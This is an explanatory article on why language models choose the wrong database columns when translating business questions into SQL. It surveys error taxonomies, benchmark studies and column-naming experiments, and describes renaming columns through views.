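# Why language models choose the wrong columns when turning business questions into SQL, and how to measure it

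## What happens when a model turns a business question into SQL?

Text-to-SQL, also called NL2SQL or NL-to-SQL, is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Companies want it because they keep their sales, invoices and customer records in databases, and many people who need figures from those records don't know how to write a query. Early systems used handwritten rules and templates, which worked in narrow domains but poorly on unfamiliar databases. Newer systems use language models instead. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one such system, an assistant that answers employees' questions on a data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users.

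Sometimes the model writes a query that the database cannot run, and an error message appears. It is more troublesome when the query reads the wrong column but still runs and returns a plausible number, because nobody gets a warning and the number may go straight into a slide.

### Tables, columns and a first query

A table, in the definition of PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used open-source database system, is a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data, such as dates or numbers. The invented table `orders` has four columns and four rows, with all dates in 2026:

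| order_dt | inv_dt | amt_grs | amt_net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Feb | 2 Mar | 120 | 100 |
| 5 Mar | 6 Mar | 240 | 200 |
| 20 Mar | 22 Mar | 60 | 50 |
| 30 Mar | 2 Apr | 360 | 300 |

Each row is one order. `order_dt` is the date the customer ordered, and `inv_dt` is the date the company sent the invoice. `amt_grs` is the gross amount, which includes a 20% sales tax, and `amt_net` is the net amount, which excludes it. None of this is written in the table, so a newcomer sees only the abbreviations.

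A manager now asks: "What was our revenue in March?" The finance department defines revenue as net amount by invoice date, so the correct query is:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amt_net)
FROM orders
WHERE inv_dt >= '2026-03-01' AND inv_dt < '2026-04-01';
```

PostgreSQL's *Querying a Table* divides a statement like this into a select list (what to return), a table list (where to look) and an optional qualification (which rows to keep). Here the select list is the sum of the net amounts, and the WHERE line keeps the rows whose invoice date falls in March. The net amounts in those three rows are 100, 200 and 50, which add up to 350. The total includes the order of 28 February, which the company invoiced on 2 March, but not the order of 30 March, which it invoiced in April.

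Real databases spread their contents over many tables and link them with keys. A primary key is a column, or a combination of columns, that identifies each row, so PostgreSQL requires its values to be unique and never missing. A fuller version of `orders` would have an order number as its primary key. It would probably also have a customer number as a foreign key, which means that it refers to the key of a separate table of customers.

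A join is a query that combines rows from different tables by matching values. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* joins a table of weather readings to a table of cities by city name. Only two of the three readings appear in the result, because Hayward isn't in the table of cities and an ordinary join drops unmatched rows without warning. An outer join would keep the Hayward reading and leave the missing fields empty. Joins give a text-to-SQL model more to choose: to report revenue by region from two tables, it would have to pick the columns to match them on, as well as the columns to add up and filter.

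### From the question to the query

A database's schema is the list of its tables and columns, with their names, data types and links. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of more than 100 papers and technical resources, state the task formally in terms of the schema S and the question q:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Under this formula, the system should return the query Q that is most probable given the question q and the schema S. Errors can arise because finance's definition of revenue is in neither q nor S. Unless the system adds it from somewhere else, the model has to infer it from column names like `amt_net` and from what it learned in training about how companies count revenue.

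Before the model writes any SQL, the first step is to gather the schema and any useful metadata. Metadata is information about the data, such as column descriptions, units, keys, allowed values and owners. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's agent collects column names and types, past queries, descriptions by in-house experts, and the code that produces each table. It also searches company documents and chat, and it keeps corrections from earlier conversations. Where that information is missing or stale, the agent queries the tables directly. Some companies go further and maintain a semantic layer, a set of definitions that ties business terms to fixed columns, filters and formulas. Anthropic's data team takes a similar approach. InfoQ (2026) quotes its aim of turning "weekly active users" in an employee's question into one specific, governed entity in the data model.

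The next step is schema linking, in which the model matches the question's words to tables and columns. Some systems use a separate prompt for this step, and in others the model does it while writing the query. The survey's example, "How many orders were placed in 2023?", is easy because the table has a column called `year`. The manager's question is harder, because "March" could refer to either of two date columns and "revenue" to either of two amounts. Real warehouses have even more candidates. Anthropic (2026) observes that, as a business grows, wide tables built for less technical colleagues often lead to overlapping views with inconsistent definitions. An OpenAI employee quoted by Xu and colleagues complains of the same problem in near-identical tables: "Some include logged-out users, some don't."

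The model then writes the query and the database runs it. With two candidates for the date and two for the amount, the manager could receive any of four answers:

| Date column | Amount column | Sum | Result | Error against 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inv_dt | amt_net | 100 + 200 + 50 | 350 | none |
| order_dt | amt_net | 200 + 50 + 300 | 550 | 57% too high |
| inv_dt | amt_grs | 120 + 240 + 60 | 420 | 20% too high |
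| order_dt | amt_grs | 240 + 60 + 360 | 660 | 89% too high |

All four queries run without an error. The wrong figures are plausible because each correctly answers some other question. Customers placed orders with a net value of 550 in March, and the company invoiced 420 that month, including tax. A manager who expected "about 400" would probably accept the 420.

### Reported errors and silent errors

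If the model had written `SUM(revenue)` instead, the database would have returned an error, because the table has no column of that name. PostgreSQL gives each type of error a five-character code, such as 42703 for a column that does not exist, 42P01 for a missing table, 42702 for an ambiguous column name, 42804 for mismatched data types, and 42601 for a syntax error. A text-to-SQL system can pass the error message back to the model and prompt it to try again.

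These checks compare the query with the grammar of SQL and with the schema. A query that reads `order_dt` when it should read `inv_dt` passes them all, because both columns exist and both hold dates. The amount columns can be swapped just as easily. PostgreSQL gives the same code for successful completion, 00000, whether the query returns 660 or 350. Foreign keys don't catch the mistake either. In the PostgreSQL manual's example, a foreign key prevents the database from storing a weather reading for Berkeley because Berkeley is missing from the table of cities. This keeps the stored data consistent, but it doesn't establish which column a manager means by "revenue".

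Benchmarks give some idea of how often errors are silent. A text-to-SQL benchmark is a collection of questions with databases and, for each question, a reference query treated as correct. Dave and colleagues describe four that come up often. Spider, the simplest, has 10,181 questions over 200 databases from many fields. BIRD has 12,751 questions over 95 databases, with larger volumes of real data. Spider 2.0 has 632 tasks from company workflows, often on schemas with more than a thousand columns. BEAVER uses private company data warehouses, with questions reconstructed from the logs of real queries.

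*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes that one text-to-SQL model, CodeS, made on the two older collections, BIRD and Spider. It separated semantic errors, where the SQL is valid but has the wrong meaning, from syntax errors, in which it included references to tables and columns that do not exist. Semantic errors made up 658 of the 667 errors on BIRD and 168 of the 170 on Spider, so the database would have flagged fewer than 2% of the mistakes. Besides wrong columns, the semantic errors include faulty filters and operators, as when a user asks for students without friends and the query returns the students who have them. CodeS is an old model, but newer models are unlikely to write worse SQL grammar, so the share of errors that a database can catch has probably not grown.

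People who write SQL for a living have the same problem. Xu and colleagues say common mistakes that "can silently invalidate results" include many-to-many joins, misplaced filters and unhandled empty values. They show a query of more than 180 lines and concede that checking whether it reads the right columns is not easy.

### Fixed pipelines and coding agents

Text-to-SQL systems differ in when they look at the database. A fixed pipeline runs the same steps in the same order for every question. In the canonical version that Dave and colleagues set out, the system first prunes the schema to the part that seems relevant, then converts the question and the pruned schema into numerical form. The model writes a query, and the system runs it as a test. If the test fails, the model gets one chance to repair the query. For the manager's question, the pipeline would pass `orders` to the model, which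 would write one of the four queries. That query would pass the test, so the repair step would never start.

In *FlexSQL*, Pham, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the main problem with pipelines is that later repair can catch syntax errors but cannot help if the model picked the wrong table or misunderstood a column at the outset. They propose instead an agent that can return to the database at any point.

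A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command or query, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a small SQL agent with five tools that let it list the tables, read a table's columns, check a draft query without running it, run the query, and compare the answer with the original question. If the database reports an error, the agent rewrites the query and tries again. *AgentSM* (2026) divides the usual work of such agents into exploring the data, writing and running queries (often in parts), and validating the response.

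A patent database example from Pham and colleagues shows most clearly what exploration can add. The question asks for patents in materials science from the first quarter of 2014 and how many earlier patents each one cites. None of the 48 tables has "materials science" in its name or column names. The database records the subject as codes, MS-01 to MS-09, in the `field_code` column of the `TECH_CLASS` table, and only a look at the stored values reveals this. One older system missed that table and returned every patent filed in the quarter. Another found the table but added up three kinds of citation, which inflated the count about tenfold. The new agent listed the tables, inspected the likely one, read the distinct values of `field_code` and ran a trial count on the dates before it wrote the full query. Because the word "earlier" was ambiguous, it also drew up several plans and used the result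 that most of them agreed on.

Pham and colleagues also tried their method on Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the part of Spider 2.0 that runs on Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, the agent answered 57.7% of questions correctly when its only tool was one for running queries. With the exploration tools and instructions added, it answered 66.0% correctly, and the average time per question rose from 216.5 to 288.5 seconds. Both versions were agents that could query the database freely, so the test doesn't compare agents with pipelines. The score measures whether the whole answer is correct, so the eight-point gain could come from better joins or filters as much as from better column choices.

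The evidence is more direct for columns that do not exist. Dave and colleagues report a pilot study for TRUST-SQL, a system from March 2026 that starts without the schema and has to discover it. Before writing any SQL, the agent must commit to a list of tables and columns it has verified. References to nonexistent tables or columns, which a database would have reported as errors anyway, made up 26.4% of failures in the basic comparison system and 2.8% once this checkpoint was in place.

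An agent that explores the `orders` table can learn only some of what it needs to answer the question. It could read the four rows, see that `amt_grs` is always 20% higher than `amt_net`, and conclude that the difference is tax. It could also see that invoices follow orders by one to three days. But no value in the table records that Finance counts revenue by invoice date. OpenAI's agent investigates and tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong, for instance when a query returns no rows, but a result of 550 does not look wrong. *AgentSM* notes that agents also vary from one run to the next. The same question could therefore return 350 in one run and 550 in another.

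The agent has to find the definition outside the table. OpenAI's data agent can search the company documents that hold the canonical definitions of key metrics. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does part of the search in advance by reading the code behind important tables every day and storing what it finds. When an employee asks about revenue, VentureBeat reports, the data agent looks up which tables Codex has mapped to revenue. If that mapping points to the order date, the agent will return 550 every time.

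## What kinds of column error occur, and how often?

A query that counts March revenue by order date instead of invoice date uses one wrong column. Several research groups have sorted failed queries by cause. The share they attribute to column errors ranges from about a tenth to more than half, partly because the groups define "column error" differently.

NL2SQL-BUGs has the most detailed set of error categories, with 9 categories divided into 31 subcategories. Liu and colleagues built it to test whether language models can spot a faulty query. It contains 2,018 pairs of a question and a query. In 1,019 pairs the query is correct, and in the other 999 it runs but doesn't answer the question. Three systems, RESDSQL, CodeS and CHESS, generated the queries for questions from BIRD. Two doctoral students labelled the wrong queries independently, and an SQL expert helped to settle their disagreements.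 The students' agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Mismatched, redundant and missing columns

Liu and colleagues call columns "attributes" and distinguish three ways to get them wrong.

An attribute mismatch occurs when a query reads a column that does not hold what the question asks for. One BIRD question asks for the full names of at least five superheroes with blue eyes, but the query returns their superhero names. Another asks which race had the fastest first lap, but the query returns a lap time in milliseconds. A user would notice the lap time at once, but the superhero names are harder to catch because they are still names. Both queries are BIRD's own reference queries, so the systems under test are not the only source of this error.

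Attribute redundancy means that the query includes a column nobody asked for. For example, a query meant to find which atoms can bond with lead returns two columns of atom identifiers where one would do. A missing attribute is a column that the answer needs but the query leaves out. In a Spider benchmark example, the query should return the name, date and result of each battle but returns only the name and date.

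An extra column in a list of results is a nuisance and a missing one is easy to see, but neither error is visible in the result of a calculation. Suppose the company in the `orders` example kept refunds in a separate column, and Finance subtracted them from revenue. A query that left out the refunds would return a single total that looked plausible but was too high.

### Tables, join keys, values and conditions

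Some categories besides these three also include wrong-column errors. A query that reads the wrong table also reads the wrong columns, but Liu and colleagues label it a table mismatch. They also count faulty joins as table errors. In one of their examples, a query that should list students with their grades matches the student's number to the enrolment record's own number instead of the student number stored in that record. The query uses the right tables and a wrong column, but they label the error "join condition mismatch".

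A value error occurs when a query uses the right column but searches for the wrong value. If a database stores dates as 2023-01-01, a filter for 01/01/23 is a value error, even though the user would understand either format.

Column errors are hardest to distinguish from other errors when they occur in a condition. A condition such as `inv_dt >= '2026-03-01'` has a column, an operator and a value. Liu and colleagues count a mistake as a condition error only if at least two of these are wrong. A query that filters `order_dt` instead of `inv_dt`, but for the correct dates, therefore has a column error. If it also filtered for the wrong month, it would have a condition error instead.

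One of their examples shows how a wrong column can lead to a second mistake. A user asks for students' grades in the Database course. The correct query filters the course name column for "Database", while the faulty one filters the department column for "CS". Once a model has chosen the department column, "Database" no longer makes sense as the value, so the model has to use a department instead. The label for this pair of mistakes is "condition mismatch", and the wrong column isn't counted as a column error. The same query also fails to exclude students who have no grade yet, which adds a label for a missing implicit condition.

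### How the 999 wrong queries divide

Liu and colleagues report that column and table errors are the most frequent, followed by condition and value errors. Approximate counts follow from another of their results. They measured how often six language models recognised each type of error. For attribute mismatch, all six percentages are whole numbers of 360ths, which implies 360 such labels. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table:

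| Category | Subcategories | Labels (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Column ("attribute") | mismatch, redundancy, missing | 473 |
| Table | mismatch, redundancy, missing, join condition, join type | 360+ |
| Condition | explicit condition missing, mismatched or redundant; implicit condition missing | 270 |
| Value | wrong value, wrong data format | 252 |
| Function | aggregate, window, date/time, conversion, maths, string, conditional | 175+ |
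| Other | duplicate rows, sort order, query needs rewriting | 135 |
| Clause | missing, redundant | 131 |
| Operator | comparison, logical | 40 |
| Subquery | missing, mismatch, partial query | 40+ |

A plus sign marks a minimum. None of the six models recognised a wrong join type, a faulty window function or a partial query, and the number of cases cannot be inferred from a score of zero.

The column errors consist of 360 mismatches, 53 redundant columns and 60 missing ones, together about a quarter of all labels. The proportion of wrong queries with a column error is higher, because the 999 queries have nearly 1,900 labels. It is between 36%, if every redundant or missing column occurred alongside a mismatch, and 47%, if no query had more than one kind of column error. A broader definition that included the 79 faulty join conditions and 95 mismatched conditions would raise it further.

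These figures describe only wrong queries, so they do not show how often a system fails. When several systems wrote the same query, Liu and colleagues kept only one copy. That probably removed more correct queries than wrong ones, since a question can be answered correctly in fewer ways than it can be answered wrongly. The three systems are also old by now. One is CodeS, whose errors were almost all silent, and the strongest model behind any of them was GPT-4o.

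### What goes wrong with stronger models

*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of OpenAI models: o3 from early 2025, GPT-5 from mid-2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol from mid-2026. All three ran in the same coding agent, Codex, so the model was the main thing that changed. The questions came from TAG-Bench, which combines database queries with general knowledge and judgements about meaning, and DAB (the Data Agent Benchmark), which sets analytical tasks over business data spread across several databases.

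GPT-5.6 Sol then examined the record of each failed attempt and assigned it to one of five root causes. The examples on the right are invented, and apply the causes to the manager's question about March revenue:

| Root cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread the task, or relied on an invalid proxy | treats orders placed in March as March revenue |
| Wrong data source, table, field or metric | adds up `amt_grs` |
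| Mismatched entity, join key or identifier | links orders to the wrong customers |
| Incorrect filtering, aggregation, ranking or output logic | averages the amounts instead of adding them |
| Failure of a tool, a command or the running program | the program crashes before it returns a total |

Tool and command failures declined as the models improved. Over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures came from the first three rows: misread meaning, a wrong source or field, and mismatched entities or keys. Patel and colleagues describe these as gaps in the agent's knowledge of its data environment, which better reasoning alone does not fill.

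The 60% of failures covers three causes, and only the second includes wrong columns, along with wrong tables, sources and metrics. Patel and colleagues give no separate percentage for the second cause in their discussion. The causes also overlap, but the judge had to choose one for each failure. For example, an agent that adds up March's orders by `order_dt` has both misread what "revenue" means at this company and used the wrong field.

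The judge was also the newest of the three models, so it was partly sorting its own failures. If it misinterpreted a business term while answering, it may do so again while diagnosing the answer. The sample is also small. The same paper's experiments on prepared context used 54 DAB questions. If an agent fails on 20 of those, reclassifying one failure changes two of the shares by five percentage points.

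A mistake can account for a larger share of failures without becoming more common. On DAB, the agent's accuracy rose by more than 35 percentage points between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the shares for the newer model are calculated from far fewer failures. Suppose an older agent fails on 60 questions out of 100 and picks a wrong field in 12 of them, while a newer one fails on 25 and picks a wrong field in 10. Wrong fields then rise from 20% to 40% of failures, even though the newer agent makes slightly fewer such mistakes.

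### Why other studies find different shares

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) sorted failures on their own benchmark, DAB, and found a very different breakdown. They tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the attempts that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had a faulty implementation, 31% had a faulty plan, and only 11% had selected the wrong data. In one example of wrong data selection, an agent looks for a book's language in the `description` column when the `details` column holds it.

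Much of the gap between 11% and "over 60%" comes from different definitions. Ma and colleagues count wrong data selection only where the plan was right. If an agent misunderstands "revenue" and therefore reads the wrong column, they may classify the failure as a faulty plan, whereas Patel and colleagues include it in the 60%. The benchmark also affects the rates. Of the 104 questions in the full DAB, 84% require the agent to extract values from free text, and agents often used search patterns that were too crude, such as one that found "male" inside "female". A company whose data is in tidy columns would see fewer of these failures, so column errors would make up a larger share of the rest.

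Ma and colleagues also checked how reliably a model sorts failures. One of the researchers reviewed 30 attempts by hand, and the labels from their judge, GPT-5, matched exactly in 20 cases, partly in 3 and not at all in 7. A second judge, GPT-5.4, classified 44% of failures as faulty implementation, 42% as faulty plans and 13% as wrong data selection. The share for data selection hardly changed between judges, so that low figure is fairly stable under their definitions, but the split between planning and implementation varies with the judge.

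Studies also differ in whether a failure can have more than one label. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) allowed several in *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, where they examined by hand a sample of 30 questions that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had all failed. A wrong table or column appeared in 57% of them and a missing or wrong filter in 47%, often in the same query. When at least one of these models answered a question correctly, the most common problem in the failed queries was their logic. This suggests that wrong tables and columns are concentrated in the questions that no current model can answer, but the sample is small, and the benchmark itself seemed to be at fault in 7 of the 30 questions.

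*EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark that pairs business questions with long company documents, gives each failure one primary label. A query with both a wrong column and a wrong filter therefore counts as only one of these errors, and whoever assigns the label chooses which. Of 982 failures by the model Qwen 3.6 Max, 54.6% were labeled as wrong filters.

Improving one part of a system also changes the mix of errors. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which wrong-table errors fell after the model received better written context about a company's tables. Faulty schema linking was the most common error both before and after the change, at roughly 42% to 44% of failures. The remaining difficulty was with columns, joins and how the parts of a query fit together.

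Some failures counted as model errors come from ambiguous questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) traces each of the last 64 failures of a highly accurate system. It attributes 44 to questions with more than one reasonable reading and only 12 to the model's choice of tables, columns or values.

### Column errors per question

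To know how often a system will mislead its users, a team needs the number of errors per question asked, which can't be calculated from a share of failures alone. Two recent studies come closer to providing this number.

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a commercial system that uses Claude 4.5 Opus to answer questions about financial data. In a test on 359 questions based on real user queries, FLINT failed on 117, although the SQL ran in every case. In 71 of the failures, about one in five of all questions tested, it found the right tables but chose the wrong columns. In another 30 it had the right tables and columns but a wrong filter or aggregation, and in the remaining 16 it had the wrong tables.

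But many of those errors were harmless. Under the strict test, a query is wrong if its result differs at all from the reference result, even by an extra or missing column that the user doesn't need. When Sehanobish and colleagues counted answers with such unneeded or missing columns as correct, accuracy rose from 69% to about 85% on company financials and from 65% to about 76% on transactions such as mergers. That change covers roughly 50 of the 359 questions and leaves about 20 serious column errors, or 6% of the questions. Some of these came from questions about a "stock price", which could mean the adjusted closing price, the last closing price or one of several other daily prices. In other cases the query returned an identifier when the user needed the value it stands for.

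FLINT also illustrates how the share of column errors depends on the rest of the system. Its databases store concepts as numbers (total revenue, for instance, is item 28), and FLINT looks these numbers up in a separate step. Seven other systems using the same model and databases had no such step, and between 64% and 96% of their failures contained a wrong item number. Column errors dominate FLINT's failures partly because it has removed many of the other errors.

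The second study measures errors against all queries, correct ones included. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, used tables from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. Each table has "measures", the columns that hold the figures, and "dimensions", which hold codes for things like region or school size. In one table, the code A041906 stands for schools with fewer than 101 pupils. The models received the right tables for each question, along with labels for the columns and codes. Two of the strongest made these errors on the English questions:

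| Error, as a share of queries | Claude 5 Sonnet | GPT 6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Query does not run | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Did not use all the right tables | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Wrong aggregation | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Expected measure missing | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Unexpected measure added | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Expected dimension missing | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Unexpected dimension added | 20.6% | 14.2% |

The two rows on measures are the closest to the kind of column error in the `orders` example. A model that picks the wrong measure also leaves out the right one, so one query can appear in both rows, and they should not be added together. The error rate in these rows is around one query in ten, even when the model is given the right table. The dimension errors are about twice as common, but most involve codes. When a query lacked an expected dimension, the model had usually filtered on a wrong code instead of leaving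 the filter out, which NL2SQL-BUGs would class as a value error.

Real users may see more errors than this. GPT-4.1 drafted the benchmark's questions from existing queries before experts checked them, and the English drafts tended to spell out every detail of the answer. An employee who asks for "revenue in March" leaves most of those details out. But the benchmark's tables are unusually wide and full of codes, so a company with simpler tables might see fewer errors.

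The models tended to make errors on the same questions. All four models in the study chose wrong dimensions on 45 of the 307 English questions that they all answered. Lageweg and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends more on the question and its tables than on the model.

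## Why do column names mislead the model?

A model given only a question and a schema has to choose columns mostly by name. Data types narrow the choice slightly, because "in March" needs a date column, which rules out `amt_net`. From the remaining columns, the model picks the one whose name best matches the question's words, so it makes a mistake when another column's name matches better than the right one's.

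Early systems did this matching explicitly. *RAT-SQL* (2019) checked whether each run of one to five words in the question matched all or part of a table or column name. It would match "cylinders" to a column called `cylinders`, but it would find no match for "revenue" in the `orders` table. A modern language model does better because it learned in training that revenue is an amount of money and that `amt` is short for "amount".

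### Evidence from inside the model

Few studies have looked at how a model makes this choice. In the most recent, *AttnLink*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, a schema and a list of columns, and told them to copy out one relevant column. They then measured the attention on each column just before the first word of output. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier part of its input when it produces the next word.

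In Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with no extra training for this task, one attention component ranked the columns fairly well. On a scale where 100 means every needed column ranks above all the others, it scored 92 on Spider, 80 on BIRD and 68 on part of Spider 2.0. A standard text-similarity model scored 80, 54 and 45. The language model therefore ranks the columns before it writes anything. But the experiment doesn't show how much of that ranking comes from the names, and the model was copying a column name rather than writing a query.

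*TinySQL* (2025) tested name matching more directly, on a very small model. It changed the names in either the instruction or the schema and checked which version the model used. The model took table names from the schema but column names from the instruction. This shortcut worked because the instructions in that dataset used the schema's column names, but it would fail for a manager who asks about revenue without knowing that the column is called `amt_net`.

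The order of the columns may matter too. *MCS-SQL* (2024) found that a model's choice of tables and columns depended partly on their order in the prompt, and shuffled the tables to compensate. *SQLStructEval* (2026) tested models on 200 Spider questions, giving them the same schema in different orders. The usual structure of the query changed for 128 questions with GPT-5-mini but for only 13 with Gemini 3 Pro. Queries with different structures can read the same columns, so these figures don't show how often the order leads to a wrong column.

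### How names mislead

Abbreviations are the most obvious problem. The `dt` in `order_dt` usually means "date", but in *Columbo*, Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025) found that a model sometimes expands it to "data". They tested how well GPT-4o could spell out real column names from finance, a university, a sample business database and environmental science. With a simple prompt, it got between 63% and 74% right, even when they accepted synonyms. Adding information about related tables and making the model expand each name piece by piece raised this to between 88% and 93%, which still left about one name in ten wrong.

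Homonyms are columns with the same name but different meanings. *Schema-Refiner*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a `name` column in both a product table and an employee table. If a query joins the two tables and selects `name` without specifying the table, the database returns an error because the column is ambiguous. If the query specifies the wrong table, it runs but returns the wrong names. A question about revenue "by region" carries the same risk when customers and sales offices each have a `region` column.

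Synonyms are the reverse case, where two columns have different names for the same thing, such as `cust_id` in one table and `client_id` in another. A question about "customers" matches `cust_id` more closely, which can mislead the model when the figures are in the table with `client_id`. The model may also miss that the two columns hold the same numbers and could be used to join the tables.

Generic column names don't specify exactly what the columns hold. A `status` column could record whether an order has shipped or whether the customer has paid. *Schema-Refiner* gives the example of a `salary` column that holds monthly pay. A query for employees who earn more than $50,000 a year might look for salaries above 50,000 and miss someone who earns $5,000 a month.

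A vague column name can also lead a model to search the right column for the wrong value. Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026) give an example in *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, using a BIRD question about carcinogenic compounds. The chemistry database marks these compounds with "+" in a column called `label`. The model chose that column but searched for "-", so it counted the non-carcinogenic compounds. When they renamed the column `carcinogenic_flag`, the model searched for "+".

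Columns that are nearly duplicates can mislead the model even when their names are clear. If the two date columns in `orders` were named `order_date` and `invoice_date`, the model still couldn't tell from the names which date to use for revenue.

### The SNAILS renaming experiment

Luoma and Kumar's *SNAILS* (2025) is the most thorough study of column names. They collected nine real databases that earlier text-to-SQL benchmarks had not used, and wrote 503 questions with reference queries by hand. The databases include wildlife surveys from US national parks, vehicle safety data, New York school records and a training example of SAP Business One, a business management system. The smallest has 71 columns and the SAP one has 90,477, though the models saw only some of them.

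Luoma and Kumar sorted table and column names into three levels of clarity, which they call "naturalness":

| Level | Meaning | Examples | One column at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | full English words or common acronyms | `ModelYear`, `service_name` | `vegetation_height` |
| Low | abbreviations that a non-expert can usually work out | `AccountChk`, `RecvAsst` | `VegHeight` |
| Least | unclear without documentation | `AdCtTxIRWT`, `COGM_Act` | `VgHt` |

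They then made three more versions of each schema, one with every name at the regular level, one at the low level and one at the least clear level. The prompt used the new names, and a program restored the original names in each query before the database ran it. The data, the questions and the structure of the tables stayed the same, so differences in results between the versions are due to the names. The basic prompt listed the tables, columns and data types but gave no descriptions.

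The main measure was recall, the share of the reference query's tables and columns that the model's query also used. Recall fell by about 20 percent when names went from the regular or low level to the least clear one, and the drop was similar for every model. Going from regular to low had a smaller effect. A model can usually interpret `VegHeight` about as well as `vegetation_height`, but it is less reliable with `VgHt`.

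Some of the lost recall came from weaker models misspelling names, which the database would report as an error. The measure counts tables as well as columns.

Clearer names helped only where the original names were poor. Recall rose for every model when Luoma and Kumar gave regular names to the SAP database, where only 24% of the original names were regular. A bird survey database, where 65% of the names were already regular, needed no renaming. Across all nine databases, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o did not improve overall with regular names, although they did improve on the databases with the worst names.

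Luoma and Kumar also calculated how closely name clarity and recall went together across queries. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Gemini 1.5 was among the models least affected by names, and Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, was among the most affected:

| Share of the query's names at this level | Gemini 1.5 | Phind-CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.07 | 0.20 |
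| Low | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Least | -0.16 | -0.28 |

The correlations with correct answers were similar, between -0.15 and -0.22 for the share of least clear names, depending on the model. Luoma and Kumar acknowledge that these are modest, and other factors clearly matter. But the correlations compare easy questions with hard ones, which weakens any link to names. The renaming experiment compares the same question under different names, so it gives a better idea of how much a bad name reduces accuracy.

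Very unclear names are common. Luoma and Kumar used an automatic classifier to rate how clear the names were in a public collection of more than 22,000 schemas. In about a third of the schemas, at least 10% of the names got the lowest rating. Spider and BIRD have clearer names than this collection, so scores on those benchmarks probably understate the problem.

### Do names still matter with newer models?

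The models in SNAILS date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones were already less sensitive to names. Bad names still do harm in newer tests, but the size of the effect varies between tests.

*EGREFINE* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested three text-to-SQL methods, C3, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, on Dr.Spider, a version of Spider in which 691 column names have been shortened, for example from `country` to `cntry`. All three methods used the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The abbreviations lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points. This is a mild test, since most people could read `cntry`.

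*Schema-Refiner* added homonyms, synonyms and irregular names to Spider and found much larger drops. Accuracy fell by 13 to 25 points for the DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL methods and by 4 to 7 points for MAC-SQL. The paper doesn't report results for each kind of name separately, so it can't show which lowers accuracy most. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) also found that less expressive names lowered accuracy in SPARQL, a query language for linked data.

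None of these studies repeats the SNAILS experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced every name with a meaningless code in a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the agent could not look at the schema directly, so the test largely measured how well it guessed names. A stronger model should be better at decoding `inv_dt`, but that doesn't help with `label`, because the missing information isn't in the name.

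### Renaming columns, step by step

A company can rarely rename its columns outright, because existing reports and programs depend on the old names. It can instead create a view, a saved query that users can treat as a table. For `orders`, it would look like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW orders_clear AS
SELECT order_dt AS order_date,
       inv_dt   AS invoice_date,
       amt_grs  AS amount_including_tax,
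       amt_net  AS amount_excluding_tax
FROM orders;
```

The model is given only the view `orders_clear` and writes its queries with the new column names. The database translates these into the original names, and the original table doesn't change. Luoma and Kumar built such views for their nine databases and advise starting with the least clear names.

The harder part is choosing good names for thousands of columns. EGRefine, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, does this in four steps:

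1. **Screening.** A language model reads the schema with a few sample rows and picks out column names that could confuse a text-to-SQL system. The method leaves foreign keys alone, as well as columns that share a name and type across tables, because queries probably use them for joins.
2. **Proposing names.** For each of these columns, the model suggests three new names, based on the neighbouring columns and 20 sample values.
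3. **Testing.** The method creates a temporary view for each suggestion. Two text-to-SQL systems then answer every available question whose reference query uses that column. A new name survives only if it raises their average accuracy by at least five percentage points.
4. **Creating the views.** The surviving names go into permanent views. If a primary key has a new name, the foreign keys that refer to it get the same one.

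On the abbreviated Spider schemas, the first step reduced 1,985 columns to 665, and only 81 had a new name at the end. The whole process took about 40,000 model calls, or four to six hours on one graphics processor. The accuracy figures show how much the testing step matters:

| Column names | C3 | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Spider names | 72.8% | 80.4% | 63.8% |
| Abbreviated | 70.9% | 76.7% | 59.6% |
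| Model's first suggestion, untested | 72.3% | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| EGRefine | 73.4% | 79.2% | 60.2% |

Two of the three systems did worse with untested names than with the abbreviations. All three improved with tested names, although those names were chosen using C3 and DIN-SQL on the same questions. MAC-SQL, which wasn't used to choose the names, gained only 0.6 points.

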